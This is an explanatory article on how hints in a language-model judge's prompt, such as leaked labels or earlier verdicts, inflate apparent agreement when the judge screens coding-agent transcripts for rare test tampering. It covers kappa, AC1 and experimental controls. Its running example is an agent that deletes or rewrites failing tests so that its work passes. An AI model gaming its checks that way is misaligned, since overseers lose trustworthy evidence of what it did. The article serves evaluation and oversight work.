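# Biases in language-model judges and their effect on detecting rare behaviours

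## What a language-model judge does and what its prompt can give away

A language-model judge is a large language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, that an evaluator prompts to give a verdict or a score on another model's output. Researchers and companies use such judges because models now produce far more text than people can read. The verdict depends on everything in the judge's prompt, which often contains more than the material and the criteria. It may also contain the right answer, a score from an earlier round, or a colleague's note. If such a hint matches the label that the evaluator later uses to check the verdict, the judge will look accurate whether or not it can do the task. The problem is worst when the behaviour is rare, because a judge can then agree with the labels on nearly every item and still miss many of the few real cases.

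The running example is a coding agent, a language model that works through a software task by running commands and editing files. Its transcript (or trajectory) is the record of every step. Developers usually check the result with automated tests, but an agent can pass those tests without solving the task, for example by deleting a failing test or rewriting it so that any code passes. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 transcripts and wants to know in which ones the agent tampered with its tests. That is too many for people to read, so the laboratory gives them to a judge one at a time.

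### What goes in and what comes out

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the set-up as a formula:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here *x* is the material, *C* is the context around it (usually a prompt template), ⊕ joins the two, and the model's response to the whole is the evaluation. The evaluation may be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two outputs, or a pick from a list. *C* contains both the criteria and any stray hint. The model receives everything as a single run of text, and nothing in the computation separates out the part that should not affect the evaluation.

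In practice, *C* is a template with blanks to fill in. The template in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has four: the question, the tested model's answer, a criterion and the grading instructions. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, a page of Inspect's documentation, the default instructions are to reason first and then give a grade of C or I, for correct or incorrect.

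Judges that assess agents receive more. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, the judge gets the task context, a checklist and the recorded evidence of what the agent did. It returns an overall pass or fail, a rationale, and a list of findings, each tied to a step in the record. One failed finding is enough to fail the judge's part of the assessment. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) also give the judge tools to run code, query a database or open files the agent left behind. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026) is the closest to the tampering example. It is itself an agent that reviews another agent's trajectory, and its specification includes a catalogue of cheating patterns.

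Some judges work without an answer key. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), the judge of software repairs receives the repository's name, the issue and the proposed patch, and returns a verdict with a probability. (If two replies in a row are unreadable, the main analysis counts the verdict as negative. In a screen for tampering, that convention would turn every garbled reply into a finding of no tampering.)

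The tampering judge, in its simplest form, gets one transcript and a definition of tampering, and answers yes or no.

### Counting the verdicts

To find out how good the judge is, the laboratory needs trusted labels. Imagine, unrealistically, that it has one for every transcript, and that the agent tampered in 100 of the 10,000. The judge flags 60 of those 100. It also flags 198 of the other 9,900. (The figures are invented.)

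| | Agent tampered | Agent did not tamper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 60 | 198 | 258 |
| Judge does not flag | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A transcript in which the agent tampered is a positive, and any other is a negative. The usual measures all come from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of items in which the behaviour is present: 100 / 10,000, or 1%.
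- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real positives that the judge flags: 60 / 100, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of real negatives that it leaves unflagged: 9,702 / 9,900, or 98%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real positives: 60 / 258, or about 23%.
- Percent agreement is the share of items on which judge and label coincide: (60 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.6%.

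So a judge that agrees with the labels on 97.6% of the transcripts has missed 40 of the 100 cases, and more than three in four of its flags are false alarms.

Cohen's kappa is the standard attempt to repair percent agreement. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, works through a small case. Two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and fail 10. Both pass the same 85, both fail the same 5, and they split on the other 10. They agree on 90% of the items, but chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

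The tampering judge flags 2.58% of the transcripts, and the labels mark 1%. If the judge flagged transcripts at random at that rate, it would agree with the labels on 0.0258 × 0.01 + 0.9742 × 0.99, or about 96.5%, of them. The observed agreement of 97.6% is only slightly higher, so kappa is roughly 0.33, although kappa also has problems when one label is very rare.

Papers differ over which outcome they call positive, which matters when comparing their figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a correct response as positive, so its sensitivity is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts. Jarmak treats the defect as positive, which is the natural convention when searching for misbehaviour.

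### How evaluators came to show judges the answer

Using chatbots to grade chatbots took its present shape in 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers to a question was better, and gave the same pairs to GPT-4. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. This result did much to make language-model judges accepted, but it measures percent agreement on a two-way choice, where guessing reaches 50%, whereas in the tampering example a judge that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

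Zheng and colleagues also named the first biases. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in under 24%. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. They padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that each answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. They also suspected a self-enhancement bias, in which a judge favours its own answers, but had too little data to tell.

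*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes later benchmarks that add more biases to the catalogue, including deference to authority and to majority opinion. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve kinds of bias and still found them in strong judges, though at lower rates. Its overall measure of susceptibility was 35.2 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2 for Claude-3.7-Sonnet.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 graded mathematics poorly, even on elementary problems it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. They took ten questions, presented the answers in both orders, and counted how often GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. This happened in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to work out the problem before grading, and in 3 when the prompt included, as a reference, a solution GPT-4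 had produced in a separate call.

Twenty trials on ten questions is weak evidence, and the judge wrote the reference answer itself instead of getting one from the evaluator. The lesson is still plausible, and results like this are why evaluators show judges a reference answer, which is now ordinary practice. For example, UK AISI's documentation includes a worked example for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, in which the model grader uses the dataset's answer column as its target.

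### When a reference becomes a leak

A reference answer is evidence when the judge's task is to compare an output with it. If a question asks for the capital of France, the reference answer is "Paris" whether or not the tested model answered correctly, so it does not reveal the correct verdict and the judge still has to read the output.

Suppose the laboratory wants to validate its tampering judge on 200 transcripts with known labels, and each prompt includes the expected answer, either "tampered" or "clean". The judge's verdicts match the labels closely, but they would match just as closely if the judge had copied the expected answer and ignored the transcript. The expected answer is a leak here because the laboratory checks the verdict against the same label it put in the prompt. Jarmak makes the same point about answer leakage: a judge with access to the reference answers can reproduce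 a label without evaluating anything.

As a rough test, a prompt leaks if a reader can predict the label from it without seeing the transcript. A leak is one kind of cue. A cue is anything in the prompt, other than the material and the criteria, that can affect the verdict.

Some designs fall in between. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that grade an agent's sequence of calls to software tools. In one condition, the prompt includes the correct sequence as a reference block. A program also scores each attempt against that sequence, and the study assesses the judge by how closely its grades match the program's. The covering test finds no leak, since the correct sequence alone does not determine the score of any particular attempt. But the sequence and the attempt together do determine it, so a judge can match the program by comparing two lists. A close match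 therefore doesn't show whether the judge can recognise a bad sequence without the reference. Verma and colleagues rightly run a second condition with the block removed, and they say that judges in deployment commonly have no reference.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how agents handle private information, is another mixed case. Its judges receive human annotations made for the same task, and agreement between the judges rises sharply. That rise alone doesn't show that they judge better, because judges that rely on the same annotations will agree more either way. The study partly addresses this by testing the judges against separate labels from its own authors and by reporting how well the annotators' majority label would do on its own.

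The validation prompt should match what the judge will have in real use. Nobody knows who tampered in the 10,000 transcripts, so no prompt for them can contain the answer. A validation run that gives the judge the answer therefore doesn't measure how it will perform when the laboratory deploys it.

(The word "leak" has a second use in this literature. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, apply it to sets of labels that a simple program can partly predict from surface features such as length. That is a fault in the labels and would remain with a spotless prompt. It does support a related warning of theirs, that high agreement is no proof of valid evaluation.)

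### How a label gets into the prompt

Few evaluators would deliberately write a prompt that contains the answer they want to test. The answer gets in through other context, which Brown and colleagues note is usually added with good intentions.

- **Reference block.** Inspect fills the criterion from a dataset field called "target". That is right for SimpleQA. An evaluator who stores "tampered" or "clean" in the same field, because the scoring code needs the label somewhere, prints it into every prompt that uses the criterion. UK AISI points out that behavioural evaluations often have no true answer for each sample, and advises writing the criterion into the template in that case, which also closes this route.
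- **Description of the expected behaviour.** If the laboratory made its positives by instructing an agent to tamper, a summary of that scenario may travel with the transcript. A rubric that anticipates a particular failure, one of the examples Brown and colleagues give, is a milder form.
- **File name or metadata.** A path that contains the folder name "planted_tampering" is enough. Inspect makes a sample's metadata available to custom templates along with the question and answer.
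- **Earlier verdict.** A cheap screen may have marked the transcript as suspicious, or a human reviewer may have left a note. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, describe how a score from one round persists into the next: as a tag on a revised draft, as a label from an upstream stage, or as the result of a model's earlier evaluation of its own work. The block they insert in their own tests is two lines long and gives the attempt number and the prior score.
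- **Examples.** Evaluators often add a few worked judgments to the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that three of them made GPT-4 more consistent, but they were not sure that the examples would bring no new biases. The worry was sound: in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a surplus of "yes" examples raised the judge's rate of acceptance.
- **Wording.** "Confirm that the agent altered its tests" and "Did the agent alter its tests?" ask for the same fact, and only one of them suggests the answer.

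The examples and wording in the prompt are normally the same for all 10,000 transcripts. They can shift the judge's verdicts towards yes or no, trading sensitivity against specificity, but they cannot help it identify the 100 transcripts that contain the behaviour. A reference block, scenario description, file name or earlier verdict can differ between transcripts. If it correlates with the true label, it can raise both sensitivity and specificity, the same effect as using a better judge.

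Two terms from psychology recur in the experiments on these cues. Anchoring, a term Kapetanovic and colleagues take from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is the pull of a numerical estimate towards a number seen beforehand, even an uninformative one. In the tampering screen, it would pull the judge's suspicion score towards the "2 out of 10" left over from a cheaper model. Brown and colleagues use "confirmation bias" to mean a judge's reinterpretation of evidence to fit a verdict that the prompt has suggested. A judge with this bias would find the deleted test but dismiss the deletion as routine tidying because a reviewer had called the run clean in a note.

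## The arithmetic of inflated agreement when a behaviour is rare

How much a cue can inflate a judge's measured agreement depends on how often the judge copies it. Suppose that on each transcript the judge copies the cue with probability *c*, the copying rate, and otherwise judges as it would have without the cue, with sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*. This is a toy model, and the numbers below are invented to show the mechanism.

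### When the cue is the true label

If the prompt contains the true label, every copied verdict is correct. Only the remaining share, 1 − *c*, depends on the judge's ability:

$$s' = c + (1-c)s \qquad\qquad t' = c + (1-c)t$$

A judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97% (one percentage point lower than before) evaluates the same 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain tampering. Judging blind, it correctly flags 60 of the 100 cases and wrongly flags 297 other transcripts. It agrees with the labels on 96.6% of the transcripts, but its precision is 17% and kappa is 0.25.

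Now the laboratory prints the true label in each prompt, and the judge copies it 80% of the time and otherwise judges as before. Sensitivity becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.92, and specificity becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.994. The judge finds 92 cases and raises about 59 false alarms. Agreement is 99.3%, precision is 61% and kappa is 0.73.

The judge is no better at the task. On new transcripts there is no label to print, so it falls back to 60 cases and 297 false alarms in every such batch. A laboratory that trusted the validation run would take 61% of those 357 flags, about 217, to be real, when only 60 are. It would also assume that the judge had missed 8 cases when it had missed 40. (It might notice that the flags had more than doubled since validation, and conclude that tampering was on the rise.)

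When tampering is rare, a leak is harder to notice because it barely raises percent agreement, the figure evaluators most often report. If blind agreement is *A*, agreement with the true label shown is *c* + (1 − *c*)*A*, an increase of *c*(1 − *A*). Here the increase is only 2.7 percentage points, even though sensitivity rises by 32. If the agent had tampered in half the transcripts, blind agreement would have been 78.5% and the same leak would have added 17 points.

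### When the cue is the same for every transcript

A prompt may instead contain one fixed sentence, such as "no misbehaviour expected". When the judge copies it, the verdict is correct for every negative and misses every positive, so sensitivity becomes (1 − *c*)*s* while specificity is still *c* + (1 − *c*)*t*. With *c* at 0.8, the judge finds only 12 of the 100 cases. Agreement nevertheless rises from 96.6% to 98.5%, because four in five of the false alarms also disappear, so an evaluator who compared prompts by percent agreement would keep the sentence. Precision stays at 17%, since copying removes true and false flags in the same proportion, and kappa falls to 0.13.

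Next, suppose the sentence is "misbehaviour expected" and the judge copies it just 5% of the time. The judge now finds 62 cases and raises about 777 false alarms, so it flags 8.4% of the transcripts when the true rate is 1%. It finds two more cases than before but raises 480 more false alarms. Even a small copying rate adds many false alarms in this direction, because 5% of the 9,900 negatives is 495 transcripts, nearly five times the number of real cases.

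| Prompt | Cases found | False alarms | Agreement | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60 | 297 | 96.6% | 17% | 0.25 |
| True label, *c* = 0.8 | 92 | 59 | 99.3% | 61% | 0.73 |
| "No misbehaviour expected", *c* = 0.8 | 12 | 59 | 98.5% | 17% | 0.13 |
| "Misbehaviour expected", *c* = 0.05 | 62 | 777 | 91.8% | 7% | 0.12 |
| Any prompt, judge never flags | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | none | 0 |

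The quantity *s* + *t* − 1 measures how well a judge separates positives from negatives. A judge that guesses scores 0, a perfect judge scores 1, and the blind judge scores 0.57. A cue that always gives the same answer, whether positive or negative, multiplies this score by 1 − *c*, so in this model it can only worsen the separation. Showing the judge the true label raises the score to *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.57.

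An earlier verdict falls between the two. If a cheap screen catches half the cases and wrongly flags 1% of the clean transcripts, and the judge copies its verdict 80% of the time, the judge finds 52 cases with about 139 false alarms, compared with 50 cases and 99 false alarms for the screen alone. These figures reflect deployment in one respect, because the screen's verdict will also be in the judge's prompt then. But the judge mostly repeats that verdict instead of giving the second opinion the laboratory is paying for.

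### What rarity does to agreement and precision

The silent judge in the last row of the table reaches 99% agreement because 99% of the transcripts are clean. Compared with it, the blind judge gains 60 transcripts by finding real cases and loses 297 by raising false alarms, a net loss of 237, which lowers its agreement by 2.4 points. A judge agrees with the labels more often than a silent one only if its correct flags outnumber its false alarms, that is, if its precision is above 50%. A cue that discourages flagging raises the agreement of any judge below that mark.

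Precision itself depends on how common the behaviour is. With prevalence *π*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t)}$$

As tampering becomes rarer, the blind judge's precision falls and its agreement rises, even though the judge itself stays the same. Precision is 95% when half the transcripts contain tampering, 69% when one in ten does, 17% when one in a hundred does and 2% when one in a thousand does. Over the same range, agreement rises from 78.5% to 97.0%.

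Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* works through an example with a much better detector. A language model scans each day's news for an event that has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring on a given day. It misses the event on 1% of the days it occurs and wrongly flags it on 1% of the days it doesn't. On any given day, the chance of a true flag is 0.099% and the chance of a false one is 0.999%, so about ten in eleven flags are false. Kucharski took the 1% from a leaderboard for short summaries, where the best models fabricate something just under 1% of the time, so it is an optimistic assumption about event detection rather than a measurement. He adds that a person can check each flag against its source, but that this soon takes up the time the model was meant to save.

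At 1% prevalence, the tampering judge would need a specificity of about 99.4% for half of its flags to be correct. It appeared to have almost exactly that specificity because of the leaked label.

### The kappa paradox

Kappa correctly gives a score of zero to a judge that never flags a behaviour found in 1% of items, because observed agreement and chance agreement are both 99%. Critics of kappa object that two raters can agree on most items and still get a poor score, a problem Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990 in *High agreement but low kappa*.

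Gwet (2002), in *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement*, compares two experiments on 100 subjects each. In the balanced experiment, both raters put the same 40 subjects in category 1 and the same 45 in category 2. In the skewed one, these numbers are 80 and 5. The raters agree on 85 subjects in both experiments, but kappa is 0.70 in the balanced one and 0.32 in the skewed one because it corrects for chance agreement. Expected chance agreement is 50% in the balanced experiment but 78% in the skewed one, where both raters use category 1 for most subjects. The highest possible agreement above chance in the skewed experiment is therefore 22 percentage points, of which the raters achieve 7.

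Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) give a more extreme example in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Two raters both answer yes on 90 items, split on the other 10, and never both answer no. They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this paradox of high agreement and low kappa tends to appear once one outcome makes up more than 60% of the items, for raters with equal sensitivity and specificity. A tampering screen, with a split of 99 to 1, is well past that point. In *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) found the same paradox in panels of language-model judges when nearly every verdict was "fail".

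Whether the low value is a defect depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's extreme table the raters never once agree on the rare answer. If the rare answer is the object of the search, −0.05 is a fair summary and 90% is the misleading number. The algebra supports this reading. As the number of shared negatives grows, kappa approaches

$$\frac{2 \times \text{cases found}}{2 \times \text{cases found} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

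which leaves the shared negatives out altogether. Statisticians call this fraction positive agreement, and machine-learning researchers call it the F1 score. For the blind judge it is 0.26, for the judge with the true label 0.73, and for the one with "no misbehaviour expected" 0.14, each within about 0.01 of kappa. So at 1% prevalence kappa is nearly a measure of performance on the rare class, which is a point in its favour.

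Kappa's main weakness is that its values are not comparable across datasets. The blind judge's kappa is 0.57 when half the transcripts contain tampering, 0.25 when 1% do and 0.04 when 0.1% do. Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch, which *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reprints. On that scale, the same judge's agreement with the labels would be "moderate", "fair" or "slight", depending only on how common tampering is in the transcripts.

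### What PABAK and AC1 repair, and what they hide

Statisticians have proposed several replacements. The simplest is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which Byrt and colleagues introduced in 1993. It fixes chance agreement at one half, so that

$$\text{PABAK} = 2p_o - 1$$

where *p*ₒ is again the observed agreement. This stops the score from collapsing when one label dominates. It does so by discarding everything except percent agreement, which PABAK merely puts on another scale.

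Gwet's AC1 keeps kappa's general form and changes the estimate of chance. His argument is that agreement counts as chance only when at least one rater has classified an item at random, and that two raters then coincide half the time, so chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. He estimates how often such random rating occurs from the spread of the labels. If *P* is the average share of items that the two raters mark positive, that estimate is 4*P*(1 − *P*), which reaches 1 when the labels split evenly. Multiplying by one half gives

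$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2P(1-P)}{1 - 2P(1-P)}$$

When nearly all labels are the same, AC1's chance term shrinks towards zero and AC1 approaches percent agreement. In Gwet's two experiments, AC1 is 0.70 and 0.81, while kappa is 0.70 and 0.32.

Gwet's *Inter-Rater Reliability* (2002) compares kappa and AC1 for two raters who each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The raters agree on 82% of items whatever the prevalence. When half the items are positive, kappa and AC1 are both 0.64. At 1% prevalence, kappa falls to 0.07 and AC1 rises to 0.78. Gwet considers AC1's behaviour the sensible one, because raters with high sensitivity and specificity should get a high reliability score in any population.

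Gwet's AC1 of 0.78 is a reasonable score if the aim is to certify the raters, but less so for someone who has to act on the flags. Out of 10,000 items at 1% prevalence, each of Gwet's raters flags 1,080. They share only 180 of those flags, and just 81 of the shared ones are real. Of the two scores, only Cohen's kappa, at 0.07, is low enough to hint at this problem.

The effect is stronger in the tampering example, where AC1 and PABAK both rise as the judge finds fewer cases. AC1 is 0.965 for the blind judge, 0.985 for the judge whose prompt says "no misbehaviour expected", and 0.990 for the judge that never flags anything. The corresponding PABAK values are 0.93, 0.97 and 0.98.

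PABAK and AC1 also fail to separate judges with very different uses. The judge with the "no misbehaviour" cue finds 12 of the 100 cases and makes 147 errors. A hypothetical second judge finds all 100 and also makes 147 errors, all false alarms. PABAK is 0.97 for both and AC1 is 0.985 for both, while kappa is 0.13 for the first and 0.57 for the second. Feinstein and Cicchetti called this sort of behaviour a second paradox, since kappa can be higher when raters use the labels at different rates. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two tables with 60% agreement in which kappa is 0.13 when the raters' rates are similar and 0.26 when they diverge. That does look perverse for two human raters of equal standing. But in a screen for rare misconduct, a judge that flags too much and misses nothing is usually better, and here kappa ranks the two judges correctly.

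Gwet himself cautions that such coefficients give a broad picture and cannot answer every specific question about a study. He treats agreement on one category as a separate problem and solves it by restricting the statistic to that category. Cicchetti and Feinstein similarly proposed reporting agreement on the positives and agreement on the negatives separately.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, a study of language-model judges, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) had two people compare pairs of answers, and reported PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because of the paradox. In one set of 100 pairs, the plain answer was only slightly more specific than a rival with citation-like decoration. The annotators agreed on 96 pairs and AC1 was 0.958, but both chose "better plain" only once. If all four disagreements involved that label, they agreed on it in only one of the five pairs where either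 used it. This is not a problem for the study, because the researchers built the set to be near the limit of what people can distinguish and wanted to confirm that it was. But the same AC1 in a validation of a misconduct judge would be almost no evidence that the annotators agreed on which cases were misconduct.

The verbal labels given to agreement scores can also mislead. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the Landis and Koch scale does not apply to AC1, because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values. An AC1 of 0.965 would count as "almost perfect" on that scale, even though the judge with that score misses 40 cases in 100.

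### Agreement and the judge's bias

A laboratory may care less about individual transcripts than about how often the agent tampers with its tests overall. The relevant error is then the judge's bias, which is the reported rate minus the true rate. The blind judge reports a rate of 3.57% when the true rate is 1%, so it overestimates by 2.57 percentage points.

Percent agreement determines the sum of false alarms and misses. The bias depends on their difference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, turn this observation into a proposition. If the judge agrees with the true labels at a rate *r*, the bias can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. The upper extreme occurs when every error is a false alarm and the lower one when every error is a miss. (Each needs enough items of the right kind. A judge cannot miss more cases than there are.)

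Agreement limits how large the bias can be, but the limit is too loose to help when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 100 of 10,000 transcripts. A judge with 99% agreement makes 100 errors. If all of them are false alarms, it flags 200 cases, and if all of them are misses, it flags none. The margin of error is as large as the quantity the laboratory wants to measure.

Judge errors distort comparisons between agents more. Dorner and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, agreement of *r* guarantees that two models are ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is two percentage points at 99% agreement. Suppose one agent tampers in 0.5% of its runs and another in 1.5%. A judge could agree with the labels on 99% of each agent's transcripts and still report 1.5% for the first and 0.5% for the second.

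This is a worst case, but reversals also occur with real judges. Dorner and colleagues took Claude Sonnet's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and created fictitious stronger models by correcting some of its mistakes. They then scored all the models against GPT-4's answers instead of the official key. GPT-4 is right on 84% of the questions, yet the ranking was reversed, because a stronger model disagrees with GPT-4 more often on the questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. When they instead used simulated labels that were right only 60% of the time, with errors placed at random, the ranking was almost unaffected. A ranking depends on how the errors are distributed across the models, which an agreement rate does not measure.

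A judge with zero bias reports the right number of cases on average, but it can still flag the wrong transcripts. Another proposition in the same paper covers judges whose verdicts are statistically unrelated to the truth. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts show the behaviour, and a judge flags 1% of the transcripts at random. On average, it flags 100 transcripts, which is the correct number, and agrees with the labels on 98.02% of all transcripts, but only one of its flags is correct.

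As an alternative, Dorner and colleagues suggest balanced agreement, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The silent judge scores 50% on it, the blind judge 78.5%, and the judge with the "no misbehaviour" cue 55.7%, so the measure would have exposed that cue's effect immediately. It is worse at revealing false alarms. With "misbehaviour expected" in the prompt, balanced agreement falls by only 1.4 points, to 77.1%, although the cue adds 480 transcripts for someone to read.

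### Where the copying model may fail

The model uses one copying rate for every transcript. Real judges may copy more when a case is hard, and then even a low overall copying rate can inflate agreement severely. Copying the true label changes the verdict only where the judge would otherwise have been wrong. In the example, there are 337 such transcripts (40 misses and 297 false alarms). If the judge copied the label on 80% of those and on no others, the validation run would show the same 92 cases and 59 false alarms, although the judge would have copied on only 270 of the 10,000 transcripts, or 2.7%.

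In algebraic terms, let the copying rate and the judge's chance of a correct flag both vary among the positives. The sensitivity with the true label shown is then

$$s' = \bar c + (1-\bar c)\,\bar s - \mathrm{Cov}(c, s)$$

where the bars are averages and the last term is the covariance of the two. If copying is concentrated on the transcripts that the judge handles badly, the covariance is negative and the simple model understates the inflation.

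The same correction applies to the cue "no misbehaviour expected", but here it reduces the estimated harm. If the judge copied this cue only where it would otherwise have erred, it would lose most of its false alarms and none of its 60 finds, so the cue would be an improvement. That extreme is implausible, because subtle tampering is probably a close call even when the judge catches it, and a cue that sways close calls will make the judge miss some real cases too. Still, the fall from 60 cases to 12 is based on the assumption that the judge is equally likely to copy the cue on easy and hard cases, and it may well be too pessimistic.

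Some evidence suggests that irrelevant signals influence judges most when the material leaves the verdict open. Zhao and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which had added citations, and GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations in 85.8% of the comparisons built from one question set. When one answer was plainly wrong, the judges' accuracy stayed at or above 93.0% as the instructions against citations grew stricter. The comparison is rough because the prompts varied, and the added citations are part of the answers themselves, so they are not a cue in the sense used here.

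Sensitivity and specificity also vary with the kind of item. In Khandelwal's experiment, three judges decided whether a model had failed at various tasks. They were unanimous on all the reasoning tasks and split on a third of the instruction-following ones. Each category had only 15 tasks, so these rates are imprecise, but a judge validated on one mix of transcripts may have quite different error rates on another.

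Another assumption of the model is that the judge copies "tampered" as readily as "clean". Suppose instead that, when shown the true label, it copies "clean" 80% of the time and "tampered" only 20%. The judge then finds 68 tampered transcripts instead of 92, while agreement falls from 99.3% to 99.1%. Nearly all the inflation in agreement comes from copying "clean", because nearly all the transcripts are clean. An evaluator who estimated a single copying rate from the rise in agreement would therefore learn how often the judge copies "clean" but almost nothing about how often it copies "tampered".

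Finally, a cue such as the label "tampered" might lead the judge to search the transcript more thoroughly and find a deleted test it would otherwise have missed. This would be a real gain in detection, but the laboratory would lose it in use, when the label is absent. The totals in the validation table would look the same as if the judge had copied the label. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to vary the cue deliberately and, in particular, check what the judge does when the cue is wrong.

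## How an experiment separates copying from judging

Suppose the tampering judge agrees with the labels on 88% of a test set when it isn't told the expected answer, and on 95% when each prompt states it. The rise in agreement does not show whether the judge used the answer as evidence, by searching the transcript more thoroughly, or just repeated the answer.

A judge's explanation is good evidence of copying if it cites the cue, but leaving the cue out is no evidence against copying. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented labels to answers, such as a date or a claim that a human had written the text. The labels shifted the verdicts, but none of the explanations mentioned them. In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, by contrast, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, then failed the run, writing that it deferred to an expert's view.

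### Four arms on the same items

A better test varies the cue and keeps everything else fixed. The laboratory runs every transcript through the judge under four conditions, or arms:

| Arm | Line added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| Correct cue | "A reviewer marked this transcript as tampered" (or "as clean"), matching the label |
| Wrong cue | The same line with the opposite label |
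| Placebo cue | "A reviewer opened this transcript on Tuesday" |

Comparing placebo with blind shows how much any extra line changes the verdicts. This effect can account for all of an apparent bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. A note that assigned one of the two assistants an identity, such as "refugee", changed about 3% of verdicts beyond chance. A control note that said "software engineer" changed about 4%. Without that control, the 3% might have been mistaken for prejudice.

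Other studies use different controls. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each targeted wording change with 20 random substitutions of equal length in the same part of the text. *Faithful or Fabricated?* compares irrelevant labels with blind judging. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), which concerns users' messages to chatbots, includes a neutral message, also to rule out an effect of format alone.

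Comparing the correct cue with the placebo measures the total benefit of seeing the label, however the judge uses it. The wrong cue exposes copying, because a judge that copies a false "tampered" label will change its verdict, while one that treats the label as a reason to look harder will find nothing and keep its verdict. Comparing the correct cue with the wrong one also holds the length, source and tone of the line constant.

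An experiment without the wrong-cue arm can mistake a bias for skill. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse of two answers, the typical typed decision model became more accurate, rising from 66% to 81%. When they added it to the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. The models were marking down whichever answer had the citation. (These citations are again part of the answers and not cues, but the logic of the design is the same.)

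The wrong cue has to be plausible, because a test whose wrong cues are easy to reject will probably understate copying. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studied judges that check the values an agent passes to software tools, and changed a single value in the reference text. On the two benchmarks where the wrong values came from real models, all four judges accepted correct values less often, by 15 to 57 percentage points, and wrong values more often, by 20 to 58 points. This pattern did not hold on a third benchmark, where a rule generated the wrong values and the judges seldom accepted them even without a reference. The corrupted reference in *AgentJudgeBench* comes from another task with the same structure, so it at least has the right form.

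A judge can have good reason to follow a wrong cue. If reviewers are nearly always right, it should rely on a reviewer's note when the transcript is ambiguous. The laboratory still needs to know that the judge does this, because the note will be missing when the judge is in use. In some tasks, following the cue is the correct behaviour. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaces the reference answers to factual questions and treats following the replacements as correct, because its protocol defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the reference supplied. A wrong-cue arm reveals a fault only if the item itself can contradict the cue.

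### Estimating the copying rate

The simplest measure is the judge's agreement when shown the correct cue minus its blind agreement, which is 95% − 88%, or 7 percentage points. To find out how much of this difference is inflation, the laboratory needs the follow rate, the share of wrong-cue items on which the verdict matches the cue. Suppose it is 34%.

That figure overstates copying. With only two possible verdicts, every error matches the wrong cue, and this judge errs on 12% of transcripts even when it judges blind. If *f* is the follow rate, *e* the blind error rate and *c* the copying rate, then *f* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*e*, and so

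$$c = \frac{f-e}{1-e} = \frac{0.34-0.12}{1-0.12} = 0.25$$

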